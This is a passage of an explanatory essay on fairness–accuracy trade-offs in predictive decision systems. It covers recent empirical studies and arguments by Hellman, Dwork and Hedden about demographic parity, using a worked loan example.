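Rodolfa and colleagues give a similar explanation. When places are scarce, people just above and just below the threshold are likely to have the outcome, so small shifts can equalize recall. They expect larger losses in accuracy where places are plentiful or where the features predict much less well for one group. In the jail data, though, they tried lists of many lengths and found no loss at any length.

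A small change in precision is an even smaller change in the error rate that the theorems bound. The school data cover about 300,000 students a year, and one percentage point of precision is 100 of the 10,000 places. Giving a place to the wrong student instead of the right one adds two errors, so a one-point drop in precision raises the error rate by 200/300,000, or less than 0.1 percentage points.

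None of this shows that the labels are right. The researchers measured both recall and precision against jail bookings, which depend on policing, just as rearrests do.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of standard datasets still find a trade-off between fairness and accuracy when accuracy is measured against recorded labels. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) reports that accuracy generally fell as fairness rose on the Adult, COMPAS, MEPS and German Credit data, and that each further gain in fairness over the ordinary model tended to reduce accuracy by more. This pattern fits the convex frontier of Menon and Williamson.

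The accuracy loss varies a lot between models. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports on three models trained on the FairGround data, whose parity gaps all fell by 96% to 97%. Gradient boosting lost 0.159 in accuracy, logistic regression 0.148, and a random forest only 0.010. A population has only one accuracy cost of parity, so most of that spread must come from the models and how the researchers adjusted them. On COMPAS and Folktables, the losses were 0.035 or less, and one COMPAS model became slightly more accurate.

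Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found no general conflict between accuracy and fairness in American property taxes. Using 26 million home sales from 2,844 counties, they compared sale prices with official assessments, which tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. They called an assessment system fair if it did not overtax cheap homes in this way. When they simulated assessments with additional property features, accuracy improved in most cases, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time.

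A perfect assessment is also perfectly fair by this measure, so the base-rate bounds for demographic parity don't apply. Existing assessments are also far from the best possible ones. The frontier forces a trade-off only on assessments that have reached it, so an assessor with a poor model can improve accuracy and fairness at the same time. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a trade-off would eventually appear as models improve.

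### Does a positive bound count against parity?

Suppose the labels are right and parity lowers accuracy by 0.12 in the two-group example. For every 100 applicants, parity gives loans to 20 more people in group 2, of whom 4 repay and 16 default. The bound includes only the difference, 12 extra errors. Refusing a good borrower has the same weight as a default in this measure, which doesn't account for who is harmed.

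If a wrongful refusal is more than four times as bad as a default, these 20 loans do more good than harm. But a lender who weighed the errors that way would accept everyone anyway, so this supports a lower threshold rather than parity. Anyone arguing for parity has to explain why group rates matter, or why people with the same score should have different chances.

Past injustice is one such reason. People may default more often because employers underpaid them or banks refused their parents mortgages. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that decision makers have a reason not to compound an earlier injustice by using its effects against its victims, though other reasons can outweigh it. On this view the 12 errors are real, but it may be fair for the lender to bear them. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) instead evaluates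 predictions against a fictitious, fairer world, in which the trade-off can disappear. That may be the right standard for judging a person's merit, but whether a loan is repaid depends on the borrower's actual circumstances.

Critics also object to demographic parity for reasons other than lost accuracy. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had already made a version of Hardt and colleagues' objection. They warned that a hostile company could deliberately choose unqualified members of a minority, so that their later failure would seem to justify discrimination. They proposed treating similar people similarly. The best fair rule in the example prevents the deliberate choice of unqualified people because it accepts the highest scorers in each group, but it gives a low scorer a 50% chance of a loan in group 2 and none in group 1. Whether those two people are similar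 depends on whether the score is right, which is part of the dispute over labels.

Brian Hedden's 2021 article *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* describes people in two rooms, each person holding a coin with a known bias. Someone predicts how each coin will land from its bias alone. This seems perfectly fair to everybody, yet if the rooms have different mixes of coins, the predictions can violate demographic parity and equalized odds. Hedden concludes that, of the criteria he considers, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. If the coins land heads 90% or 20% of the time, his rooms match the two-group example. If he is right, fairness in prediction doesn't require parity from the lender, and the 0.12 needs some other justification. But Hedden's people are in their rooms by chance, whereas real groups have histories, which Hellman's argument is about.

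Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that we can use accurate scores to decide what to believe about people, but fairness is largely about how to act on those beliefs. Her argument supports comparing error rates rather than acceptance rates, but it also implies that we can't determine what a lender should do from a bound on accuracy alone.

People who defend parity as a policy can treat the bound as the minimum loss of accuracy that parity requires, and may decide that the loss from full parity is too large. The four-fifths rule is less strict. In the two-group example, the lender could meet it by accepting 60% of group 1 and 48% of group 2, which would reduce accuracy by 0.084 instead of 0.12.
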